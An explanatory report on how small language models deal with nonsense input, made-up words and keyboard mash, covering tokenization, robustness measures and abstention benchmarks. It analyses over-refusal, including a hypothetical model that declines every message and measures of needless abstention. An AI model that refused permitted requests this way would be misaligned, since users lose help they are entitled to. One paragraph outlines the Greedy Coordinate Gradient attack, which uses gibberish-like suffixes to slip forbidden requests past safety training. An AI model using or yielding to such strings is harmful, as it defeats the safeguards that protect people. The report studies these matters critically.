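# How small language models handle nonsense, broken sentences and emotional sounds, and how they are trained for it

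## Small language models, unusual input and what counts as a good reply

A small language model is a language model small enough to run on a phone, laptop or similar device without connecting to a data centre. Like larger models, it continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. A chat assistant is a language model trained further to reply to people. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Small models have between a few hundred million and about four billion parameters.

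People sometimes send small language models unusual input, which means made-up words, keyboard mash, broken sentences and emotional sounds such as "aaaargh". Some of these messages have a right answer and some have none, so a reply that suits one can be wrong for another.

### Which models are small

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. This report sets it at roughly 4 billion parameters, in line with *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2025), which studied 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. *Consumer Inference Systems*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, instead counts a model as small if it fits into 8 GB of memory after compression, with room for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). That rule includes models such as Qwen3.5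 9B. It is probably the better rule for someone choosing a phone app, but this report uses parameter counts because research papers report them.

Even a model's parameter count can depend on which parameters are included. Google's Gemma 4 family, released in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), includes two models for phones, E2B and E4B, where the "E" stands for "effective". Google DeepMind lists E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total, and E4B at 4.5 billion effective and 8 billion in total. The totals are higher because they include large lookup tables, which add little computation. By effective size, E2B counts as small and E4B is slightly too large.

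Alibaba's Qwen family also includes small models, such as Qwen3.5-2B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the family's newest open release as a model for local deployment, but with 35 billion parameters it is not a small model. The "A3B" in its name means that about 3 billion of those parameters are active at a time. A third family is LFM3, from the company Liquid AI. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter text model takes up about 1 GB when each parameter is compressed to 4 bits, and the engineers tuned its design on hardware that included a Samsung phone and a Raspberry Pi.

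Small language models already run on many phones. Gemini Nano, the model that Google builds into Android, runs on more than 140 million devices. The Decoder reports that it powers suggested replies and audio summaries on them. Its next generation builds on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) lists offline uses on the Pixel 10 such as trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart home controls. Google also has a 270-million-parameter model, FunctionGemma, that turns a spoken or typed request into a command for another app, such as switching on the flashlight, adding a contact or sending an email. A model that can send email might act on a message typed by accident in someone's pocket, while a chatbot that misread the message would only write a silly reply.

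### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which has a number. The model works on these numbers rather than directly on letters. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a byte (the unit of computer storage that holds one English letter).

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Developers run the procedure once over a large body of text, before they train the model. It starts from single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and LFM3 has one of 128,000, so they will often split the same odd string differently.

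Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* gives a small example in which the whole text consists of "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The most common pair of adjacent letters is "u" and "g", which appears 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs", so "ug" becomes a token. After a recount, the most common pair is "u" and "n" with 16, so "un" becomes a token. Then "h" and "ug", which appear together 15 times, merge into "hug".

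Stop there, with three merges learned. To encode new text the tokenizer splits it into single letters and replays the merges in the order in which it learned them. Three strings of four letters then come out as follows:

| String | Kind | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| hugs | ordinary word | hug, s | 2 |
| snun | made-up word | s, n, un | 3 |
| gpsn | keystrokes | g, p, s, n | 4 |

GPT-4's tokenizer shows the same pattern. In UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026), it splits the string "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!" into 13 tokens. The four ordinary words and the exclamation mark take one token each, while "soooo" takes two, "rrrracing" four and "Kannapolis", a town in North Carolina, two. In another UNC Charlotte example, "cat" is a single token and "perplexing" splits into "perplex" and "ing".

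A string's token count depends on how often the string appeared in the text the tokenizer learned from, and only indirectly on its meaning. In a comparison from the University of New Mexico, "Tokyo" stays whole, while the correct Spanish spelling, "Tokio", splits in two. Nonsense can also have a low token count. The tokenizer could learn merges for a run of keys that thousands of people have typed, and an invented word with a familiar stem and ending may need only two tokens. A high token count is therefore only a hint that something is odd.

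A byte-level tokenizer can encode any string, because all text can be broken down into bytes. It therefore doesn't raise an error or flag unknown words. "Gpsn" reaches the model as a list of valid numbers, just as "hugs" does, so any detection of nonsense has to happen in the model.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training uses most of the data. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. Liquid AI pre-trained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model. Qwen publishes one with 2 billion parameters and recommends it for further training and research, "not direct interaction".

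Messy text shows the reason for that warning. A base model continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of badly typed text is more badly typed text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary questions cut into single characters, a form absent from their training. The models processed the questions much as if they contained misspellings. One base model, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear". It had picked up something of the request but replied as if the request had been badly typed.

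The next stage is instruction tuning, which turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on pairs of requests and replies. For LFM3 this stage took 1.75 trillion tokens. Usually only the reply counts towards the training error, so the model sees the request but doesn't practise producing it. Pairing a request full of typing errors with a clean reply therefore teaches the model to answer such requests without teaching it to make the errors. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model's own attempts are scored.

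A chat template is a fixed pattern of special markers around each turn that shows whether the text comes from the developer (the system role), the user or the assistant. Zheng and colleagues instruction-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, changing one part of the training at a time. They concluded that this separation into turns lets the model reply fluently to text split in unusual ways.

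Because of the template, the model replies even to nonsense such as "gpsn", where a person might just wait for the next message. Whatever the user typed, the software closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's, and the model then produces what usually follows, which is a helpful answer.

### Out-of-distribution, ambiguous and hostile text

Out-of-distribution input is input of a kind that was absent or very rare in a model's training data. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) formally defines it as input from a distribution $D_{test}$ that differs from the training distribution $D_{train}$. Because the definition depends on the training data, a message can look strange without being out of distribution. "Ugh" and "lol", for example, are unlike most dictionary words but are common on the web. In less obvious cases, outsiders can seldom check whether the training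 data contained similar input. Google DeepMind states that Gemma 4's training text includes web documents in over 140 languages and that it filtered the data for quality. The filtering probably removed a fair amount of gibberish, but outsiders don't know how much keyboard mash remained.

Ambiguous input has more than one plausible reading. "Can you book it?" is ordinary, in-distribution English, but a model can't act on it without knowing what "it" is. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes ambiguity as general noise, together with spelling and grammatical errors. That grouping is reasonable for a survey of what can be wrong with a prompt. For judging replies, it is better to separate ambiguity from these errors, because a model should answer a misspelt question but may need to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

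Attacks differ from both because someone has built the text to make the model fail, for instance to get past its safety training. An attack can still look exactly like mash. One well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of tokens to attach to a forbidden request, and the strings it finds tend to look like gibberish. Kumar and Mishra note that attackers have also used plain typing errors. Unlike accidental mash, attack strings come from a search for text that makes the model fail, so a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to how it handles a cat on a keyboard. Zhang and colleagues use the term "adversarial robustness" more broadly, to cover all noise in prompts, including accidental typos.

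### Two senses of robustness

Robustness in the broad sense means that a model keeps working properly when its input varies. For unusual input, this involves two different requirements, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues has a formula for each.

Let $X$ be a clean question, $Y$ its right answer, and $X'$ the question after damage. One demand is

$$Y' = Y$$

Recoverable input is damaged text whose meaning a reader can still work out. It should get the same answer as the clean version. For example, the correct reply to "Waht is teh captial of Frnace" is Paris, and asking the user to rephrase counts as a failure.

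The other demand is

$$LLM(X') \in \{Y', NotKnown\}$$

Here the model may either answer or admit that it does not know. Zhang and colleagues have in mind questions beyond the limits of a model's knowledge. Empty input, such as random keystrokes, contains no request or statement to work out, so there is no $Y'$ and the model can only admit that it does not know. This is called abstention, and it includes declining to answer, saying that the input was not understood, or asking what was meant. Asking is usually the most useful, since a person who typed "gpsn" may well have something to say.

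A model that returns *NotKnown* to every message fully satisfies the formula if it is taken literally, so the measures below have to account for this case.

Some input, such as "Aaaargh", expresses a feeling but makes no request. It has no answer to preserve, so the requirement to keep the answer constant does not apply. A definition of the word "argh" would be a poor reply, and so would "I did not understand your message", because the message does convey a feeling. Something like "That sounds frustrating. What happened?" is better because it acknowledges the feeling and asks about the cause. How far a reply should go in naming the feeling is open to argument, as the same letters can express rage, pain or disappointment.

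### Four measures and a worked example

Two of the measures apply to recoverable input. The accuracy drop is the score on clean questions minus the score on the damaged versions. Retention, the share of clean performance retained, is the damaged score divided by the clean score. Two tests can show similar drops but different retention. Zheng and colleagues tested OLMo 2, which at 7 billion parameters is not a small model, on text cut into tokens at random points. Its score fell from 22.7 to 17.5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH and from 77.0 to 71.4 on the reading test DROP. The drops are 5.2 and 5.6 points, but retention is 77% on MATH and 93% on DROP because the clean MATH score was much lower.

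Retention also doesn't show how accurate the model was to begin with. On Scaria and colleagues' clean test of 2,018 general-subject questions, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters got 42% right and Phi-4 Mini got 97%. A model that scores 42% could retain all of its accuracy and still get most questions wrong. All twelve instruction-tuned models in that comparison scored above 95% for grammar, so a fluent reply to a garbled message is no evidence that the model understood any of it.

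The other two measures are of how often the model abstains. The rate of suitable abstention is the share of empty messages on which it abstains, and the rate of needless abstention is the share of ordinary messages on which it abstains.

Three imaginary models each get 1,000 ordinary questions, the same 1,000 with typing errors, and 200 strings of random keystrokes. Model A correctly answers 800 of the ordinary questions and 600 of those with typing errors, and abstains on 80 of the random strings and 20 of the ordinary questions. Model B correctly answers 500 of the ordinary questions and 450 of those with typing errors, and abstains on 140 of the random strings and 100 of the ordinary questions. Model C replies "Sorry, I didn't understand that" to everything.

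| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy with typing errors | 60% | 45% | 0% |
| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| Retention | 75% | 90% | undefined |
| Suitable abstention | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Needless abstention | 2% | 10% | 100% |

Model C is useless, even though it has a perfect score on nonsense and the smallest accuracy drop of the three. A test made up only of keyboard mash would rank it first. When the rate of needless abstention is subtracted from the rate of suitable abstention, A gets 38 points, B gets 60 and C gets 0. Any model that abstains without regard to the input gets about 0 on this measure, whether it abstains always, never or at random.

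Model B keeps more of its clean performance than model A, but this doesn't settle which is better, because A still answers 150 more of the misspelt questions correctly. The comparison also depends on how common nonsense is. If 10 messages in 1,000 are mash and the rest are ordinary, model B abstains suitably about 7 times and needlessly about 99 times, against 4 and 20 for model A. When mash is that rare, a few percentage points of needless abstention outweigh almost any gain on nonsense.

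A real small model shows a similar trade-off, although on hard factual questions rather than nonsense. Liquid AI reports that LFM3-1.7B has an accuracy of 7.07% and a non-hallucination rate of 92.93% on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that gives credit for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. These figures mean that LFM3 was right on 7% of the questions, wrong on under 7%, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 86%. In the same table, Qwen3.5 4B was right on about 16% and wrong on 73%.

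If the model really did not know the answers, most of that abstention was not needless. Needless abstention has to be measured on questions the model can answer, because otherwise the measure penalizes honesty. The figures do show that a model can score high for not making things up while giving very few correct answers, so neither score is very informative without the other. In its description of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind claims low "unjustified refusals" in safety tests, a related measure, but gives no figure.

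### Three hard cases

Whether a string like "asdfgh", a run of neighbouring keys, counts as empty input depends on its context. As the first message in a chat, it is empty. In "is asdfgh a safe password?" it is the subject of a clear question, and the answer is no. If an app has just asked the user to choose a password, the string alone is a complete reply. A test that labels strings without their context will therefore mark some good replies as failures. When the string arrives without context, asking what the user meant works whether they typed it at random or meant something by it, while guessing works in neither case.

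The same message can make a request for clarification suitable in one conversation and needless in another. For example, "no." is a common word with correct punctuation, and is neither damaged nor out-of-distribution. After "Shall I delete the file?" it is a complete answer, and a model that asks for clarification has abstained needlessly. As an opening message it refers to nothing, and the only sensible reply is some form of "No to what?"

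The message "help i cant aaaa" falls across all the categories. A reader can tell that the person wants help and cannot do something, but not what, and the last word is a sound. It might come from a student with an essay due at midnight or from someone who cannot breathe. A confident answer to a guessed question would be bad, and a stock apology for not understanding could be worse. A good reply treats "help" as a real request, asks what is happening, and makes it easy for the person to say that it is urgent. The abstention measures give the stock apology and the careful question the same mark, because both count as abstention, so somebody has to read the replies to messages like this one.

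## Made-up words

Researchers also call made-up words nonce words or pseudowords. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) defines a pseudoword as a sequence of letters that looks like a valid word but has no lexical meaning. The study took its pseudowords from a database of 358,534 English ones, all of one syllable.

A language model can inflect a made-up word (for example, by forming its plural), infer its meaning from the surrounding text, or flag it as unknown. A model with one of these abilities doesn't necessarily have the others. One that is good at inferring meanings may be worse at flagging unknown words, because it can always produce a guess.

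### Misspellings, rare words and invented names

Whether a string is a made-up word can depend on the sentence around it. In "our savings are dwundling", the last word is almost certainly a mistyped "dwindling", because "u" is next to "i" on a standard keyboard, so the input is recoverable. In "Grandad dwundled the clay into a ball", "dwindled" would make no sense, which suggests that "dwundled" is a made-up word.

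Rare real words can look made up. "Borborygmus", the rumbling of a stomach, looks at least as invented as "dwundle". A small model that has barely seen either string can't reliably tell which one is in the dictionary, so "I don't know that word" is a safer reply than "That isn't a word".

An invented name seems to refer to a particular thing, such as a company, a village or a medicine. The invented name "varnopril" looks like a blood-pressure drug because many of those have names ending in "-pril". If a model makes up a dose for it, somebody might take that dose, whereas making up a meaning for a word like "dwundle" usually does little harm.

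### Adding the right ending

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature, told them it was a wug, and asked them to complete a sentence about two of the creatures. Children who said "wugs" could not have heard that plural before, so they must have applied a rule. Researchers now give wug tests to language models. They usually coin new words, because "wug" has been in textbooks for decades and is probably in most models' training data.

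English plurals are an easy case. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), models usually judged sentences with novel nouns correctly 80–90% of the time or better, even without the extra training examples the researchers had prepared. The researchers attribute this to the models looking for a final "s", a shallow rule that works for words like "wugs".

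The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, has used harder items. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, to match the amount of language a child encounters. The models are tiny even compared with those that run on phones. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes baselines with about 31 million and 120 million parameters. The 2025 edition had two wug tasks. One was to choose a past tense for an invented verb, such as "veeded", "ved" or "vode" for "veed". The other was to turn an invented adjective into a noun, such as "cormasive" into "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity".

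The organisers scored both tasks by the correlation between the probability the model gives each form and the share of people who preferred that form, multiplied here by 100. The score is close to 100 if the model's probabilities rise and fall with those shares, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to give higher probabilities to the forms that fewer people preferred.

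Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, entered models that learn by filling in hidden tokens. Their training method hides a token more often if the model finds it hard to predict. In one version they also added information about the shorter vocabulary items inside each token, so that the model's representation of "doing" reflects the "ing" in it. They compared three of their models with a baseline from the organisers, all trained on 10 million words:

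| Model | Adjective to noun | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT baseline | 2.7 | 28.7 |
| Hides hard tokens more often | 41.0 | 8.0 |
| Same, hiding fewer tokens as training goes on | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Hides hard tokens more often, with word-part information | 64.0 | 1.0 |

Word-part information seems to help with the choice between "-ness" and "-ity", which makes sense because that choice depends on how the adjective ends. The scores are too unstable to support a much stronger conclusion. The 64.0 comes from a single training run, and the average over three runs was only 42 to 44. With ordinary random hiding, reducing the share of hidden tokens during training lowered the adjective score from 35.3 to 11.7. The past-tense scores did not improve. Edman and Fraser suggest that this task offers more options, including more irregular ones, and that some forms match real words, as when "scor"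 becomes "scored". They also point out that neither task has an objectively correct answer.

Charpentier and colleagues found that past-tense scores did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training text, then rose fairly steadily with more text. Scores on the adjective task were not strongly linked to the amount of text. The official tasks for 2026, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026), no longer include a wug test, so there is no newer round of results to resolve the question.

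The amount of training text may also explain differences between languages. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested how models and native speakers form the plurals of made-up nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Each noun was a real word with its first consonant changed. The models' accuracy followed a language's number of speakers more closely than the complexity of its grammar. Larger communities presumably write more of the text that models learn from.

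A model that has learned a pattern from real words may extend it to invented words differently from a person. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares models with 107 native Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs. The speakers saw two forms of each verb and had to produce a third. The models learned the irregular pattern, but none generalised it as the speakers did. The models were built only to inflect words and were not chat assistants.

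Most of this matters little to someone chatting with a model on a phone. Mistakes about meaning are more serious, but a user who reads "veeded" where most people would write "ved" will still understand it.

### Working out a meaning from context

Large language models can make sense of nonsense words as long as the grammar is intact. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in English text with nonsense strings and had the models translate the result. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". In a longer example from Lupyan and Yang (2026), *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, a model turned "At the ghybe of the swuint" into "At the start of the story". Many of the translations were close to the original text.

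Much of the evidence for what a made-up word means comes from the real words left around it. In the sentence about the zawk, "he", "a" and the ending "-ed" show that a male did something to a thing, and "ghanc" is probably an adjective. Grammar alone can't identify the zawk as a chair, because "He painted a small boat" has the same structure. A longer passage narrows the possibilities, since every guess has to fit with the others, and a stock phrase such as "at the start of the story" leaves few plausible words for its gaps.

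Both papers claim this ability for large language models, but a model with 2 billion parameters could easily have it only for stock phrases. The experiments also differ from a real conversation because every nonsense string had replaced a real word, so there was an original to recover. If a user has invented "zawk" for a story, it may have no English equivalent, and a fluent translation is just a guess.

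A user can also explain the word. Some items in COMPS, a benchmark still used in the BabyLM evaluation, test whether a model can apply such an explanation. For example, a model that reads that a wug is a robin should consider it more likely that a wug has wings than that it has some property robins lack. BabyLM models do little better on COMPS than guessing, which gives 50%. In Meyer's results for 2026, their scores range from 50.5% to 57.8%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 51.0% for a model with 12 million parameters and 51.8% for the official GPT-2 baseline, which has 124 million. These scores are a rough guide at best, because only part of COMPS uses invented words.

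They are also a poor guide to phone models, because BabyLM models see so little text. Using a new word from the prompt requires in-context learning, which is picking something up from the prompt without further training. Charpentier and colleagues note that this depends on components called induction heads, which earlier research found to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM models in 2025 could read at most 1 billion words, counting repeats. LFM3-1.7B was pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens, thousands of times the amount at which induction heads develop. That is enough text to develop the ability, but it doesn't show how reliably the model would use a definition a user has just typed.

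Learning from known words what to expect of a new one is harder still. A child who has learned that cups are cup-shaped and balls are round may come to expect any new noun to name things that share a shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tests models for this expectation with 1,040 items. In the main ones, a model is given a noun that was not in its training data and must prefer the noun's correct shape to another shape. Because both options are shapes, a model can't pass by favouring shape words. The paper reports that the models could retrieve what they had learned about trained nouns but did not form the general rule.

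### Admitting that a name is unknown

Tests of whether models admit ignorance mostly use names. For *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues combined parts of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names into names for things that don't exist, then asked models about them. A reply fails if it treats the thing as real. The smallest open models they compared have about 7 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't cover small models.

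*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a health benchmark in 15 languages, includes three small models among the thirteen it tests: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 1.5B and Phi-4 Mini. Its "out-of-distribution" questions use the names of real drugs, not invented ones, that were approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The prompt told each model to refuse if it did not know the drug, and GPT-4 judged whether it had refused. Proprietary models did best, large open models were in between, and small models and specialised medical models both did poorly. Across high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, the thirteen models' average refusal rates ranged from about 23% to 94.5%.

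A new drug's name is much like an invented word to a model whose training data didn't include it, so the result is relevant here. However, a drug usually gets its generic name during clinical trials, years before approval. Some models' training data may therefore have covered these drugs, and the scoring would count a correct answer as a failure to refuse. The test also includes only new drugs, so it doesn't measure needless refusals. One model refused 39% of the time in high-resource languages and 68% in low-resource ones such as Hausa and Somali. The drugs were equally new in every language, so some of the extra refusals probably reflect trouble with the language rather than the name.

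Other parts of CLINIC suggest that size is only one influence. Ghosh and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, told them not to answer if unsure, and measured how often they abstained. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, Qwen2 1.5B abstained on 71% of the questions and Qwen3 32B, about twenty times larger, on 72%. The medical models, including one with 8 billion parameters, abstained on 40–42%. Phi-4 Mini abstained on 91% in those three languages but on 24.5% in the low-resource languages.

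Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 Mini, the two small models closest in size, also performed very differently on a set of three hallucination tests, one of which consisted of deliberately nonsensical health questions. Llama 3.2 3B was among the strongest open models, and Phi-4 Mini was the weakest of all thirteen models. They have 3 and 3.8 billion parameters, so the difference must come mostly from something other than size, most likely training.

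### How a familiar-looking name can suppress "I don't know"

One proposed explanation for invented facts is that a model has an internal signal for whether it recognises a name, and that this signal can be wrong. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features that ideally have one meaning each. Some features were active when the model read the name of a sports player, film, song or city that it could recall facts about, and others when it could recall nothing about the name.

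By changing the strength of these features, the researchers could make the chat model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is good evidence that the features help cause refusals. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so instruction tuning probably made use of a signal that was already there.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size. When a user asks a question, features that stand for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. The mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI scientist Andrej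 Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

A made-up word that resembles real ones could cause the same error. "Varnopril" shares its ending with the real drugs lisinopril and ramipril. If that ending activates the familiarity features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features turn off, and the model continues with the uses, doses and side effects that normally follow a drug's name. An invented name like "qulbem" has no such ending, so the model should be more likely to answer "I don't know".

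This is still a prediction, because the unknown names in the Gemma experiments belonged to real but obscure people, films, songs and places. It would be easy to test by inventing names that resemble real ones to different degrees and measuring how often a small model refuses to answer about each. The prediction might also help explain the CLINIC results, because new generic drug names carry class endings like "-pril" by convention.

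Names ending in "-pril" usually belong to ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. A well-informed reply could say this and add that this one is unfamiliar. The error is to infer details about a particular drug from its class.

### One invented word, three requests

Suppose a user asks for the past tense of "dwundle". The answer is "dwundled", since English verbs with this ending, such as "handle" and "tumble", are regular. The answer doesn't depend on what the word means, so the model doesn't need to abstain.

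Suppose a user asks what "dwundled" means in "Grandad dwundled the clay between his palms until it was a smooth ball". The palms and the ball suggest "rolled", and the model should present that as an inference from the sentence. If it answers "shrank", it has followed the word's resemblance to "dwindled" instead of the context.

If a user asks only "what does dwundle mean?", the model has no context to work from. It should say that it doesn't know the word and ask whether the user meant "dwindle". This helps both a user who mistyped and one who found the word in a fantasy novel. If the model instead answered that "dwundle" means to shrink gradually, it would help the first user only by luck and would mislead the second.

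### When the user wants to play

Sometimes the user wants the model to make things up. In the University of Kansas' *Researcher talks nonsense to ChatGPT to understand how it processes language*, the researcher, Vitevitch, describes asking ChatGPT, a much larger system than a phone model, to coin words for particular ideas. It offered "rousrage" for anger on being woken and "stumblop" for tripping over one's own feet. Vitevitch found that it often just combined two existing words. A user can also ask for a definition of a made-up word. If the request is "make up a definition of dwundle", "I don't know that word" is a poor answer.

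A bare question such as "what's a zorble?" is harder to judge, because a child asking a talking toy may well want a story about zorbles, while an adult asking a phone while reading a contract wants the facts. If the app doesn't indicate which is wanted, the model can reply "I don't know of a real zorble" and then add a silly definition, clearly marked as invented. This takes one extra sentence and suits both users reasonably well, though a grader that checks only for refusals may mark it as a failure.

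Even a clearly marked joke is a bad idea when the made-up word looks like a drug name, such as "varnopril", because the person asking may have misread the label on a bottle of pills.

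## Keyboard mash, random characters and repeated letters

Keyboard mash is text typed by striking keys without choosing the letters. Some people do it on purpose to show laughter, anger or excitement, and linguists call the result a keysmash. It also happens by accident, when a toddler or a coat pocket presses the keys, and the text then usually has no meaning.

### Patterns in mash

Fingers reach some keys more easily than others, so keyboard mash isn't random. Aydın, Arıman and Erdemir, in *Are randoms truly random?*, describe three patterns: runs of neighbouring keys, alternation between the hands, and repeated switching between the same two letters. They contrast the mash "skdkfkkdkdkfkvks" with "zldLoDvPagEXf", a random string from a computer. In the mash, the right hand keeps returning to "k" while the left moves between "s", "d", "f" and "v".

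People's preference for certain keys seems to come from how their hands move rather than from the letters on the keys. In *Kinesthetic Operant Bias in Keyboard-Based Choice Behavior*, participants typing non-word sequences favoured some keystrokes so strongly that the bias obscured the effect the experiment was meant to measure. When the researchers replaced the letters with symbols to remove the bias, it grew stronger.

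Allison Park's study, introduced in UC San Diego's *San Diego Linguistics Papers Issue 11* (2022), argues that keysmashes behave like language and that people judge some as better formed than others. Computer-generated random characters are therefore a poor substitute for real keysmashes in a test. "Asdf", the first four letters of the keyboard's middle row, has an entry on Dictionary.com, according to CJR's *How ‘Keysmash’ became the way internet users expressed their emotions* (2019). A string that common is probably in most models' training data.

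### Encoding debris, held keys and empty messages

Encoding debris, which appears when software reads text with the wrong character set, can look like keyboard mash. The common UTF-8 standard stores "é" as two bytes, and a program using an older standard shows them as two characters, so "café" turns into "cafÃ©". Because the damage follows a fixed rule, software can often reverse it, and a model should answer the original question.

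Holding down a key repeats one letter. If this was an accident, there is no meaning to recover, but people also repeat letters to show feeling, as in "nooooo". An empty message has no characters, or only spaces. An app can detect this with one line of code and skip the model, which would otherwise still reply.

### Bits per letter and perplexity

Information theory measures unpredictability in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 26 letters are equally likely, each carries $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. Ten such letters carry about 47 bits, because they can form $26^{10}$, or about 141 trillion, equally likely strings.

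English is far more predictable. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and from their guesses he estimated that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the reader can see the previous hundred letters. Ten letters in the middle of an English text therefore carry about 6 to 13 bits.

Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, it is

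$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}$$

The formula takes the average number of bits per token and raises 2 to that power. A perplexity of 26 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely options. The same calculation works for single letters:

| Text | Bits per letter | Perplexity per letter |
|---|---|---|
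| One letter held down, after the first few | near 0 | near 1 |
| English with long context | 0.6–1.3 | 1.5–2.5 |
| "skdkfkkdkdkfkvks", from its own letter counts | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Random choice among the nine home-row letters | 3.2 | 9 |
| Random choice among all 26 letters | 4.7 | 26 |

The figure for the keysmash is a little too low because it was calculated with the letter counts already known, whereas a model has to pick up the pattern as it reads. Even so, mash can be closer in predictability to English than to random letters, and a held-down key is more predictable than either.

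Short messages are harder to judge because the low figures for English depend on using the preceding text to predict each letter. Letter frequencies alone give about 4.1 bits per letter, not far below the 4.7 for random letters, so a single surname can look as improbable as mash. Language models calculate perplexity per token, so a threshold chosen for one model doesn't apply to another with a different tokenizer.

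### How models reply

One failure is to invent a request. In an example from *Malformed Inputs*, a test by LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluation, the user sends "asdkj qwepoiu zxcmnv lkjhgf". The assistant offers to help with "that cancellation" and asks for a booking reference and an email address. An assistant set up for an airline has little to go on except its instructions, which probably makes a booking request the most likely guess.

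The test has six groups of messages:

- empty messages and single characters
- very long or cut-off messages
- real questions wrapped in emoji, invisible characters or encoding debris
- mixed or unsupported languages
- requests buried in pasted data
- gibberish, including mash

LatticeFlow AI's test measures how often the system returns nothing, and how often a second model judges the reply "graceful", meaning the system either found the real request or asked for clarification. Each group has its own score, so a model that asks for clarification every time can't do well on all of them. LatticeFlow AI doesn't publish any model's scores with the test, so it shows what can go wrong but gives no evidence of how often it does.

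The most detailed academic figures concern replies that never end. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sent models strings of 40 random tokens in a mixture of scripts and estimated how often the reply ran to 20,000 tokens or more. The tokens came from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, which is a small model, but the researchers used it only to make the strings. The models they tested were all larger:

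| Model | Parameters (billions) | Replies of 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 7 | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 16% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 9 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 0.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 7.2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30 | 0.1% |

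Size explains little here, since the best and worst results among the first eight models both come from 14-billion-parameter models. Eshra and colleagues link Phi-4-reasoning's result to its training to reason at length before answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B also reasons before answering.

These percentages are not rates for ordinary use. When the researchers drew the random tokens from each model's own vocabulary instead, the figure for Nemotron Nano 9B rose from 0.9% to 54.5%. They also set these models to always pick the most probable next token, which encourages loops, while many apps add some randomness.

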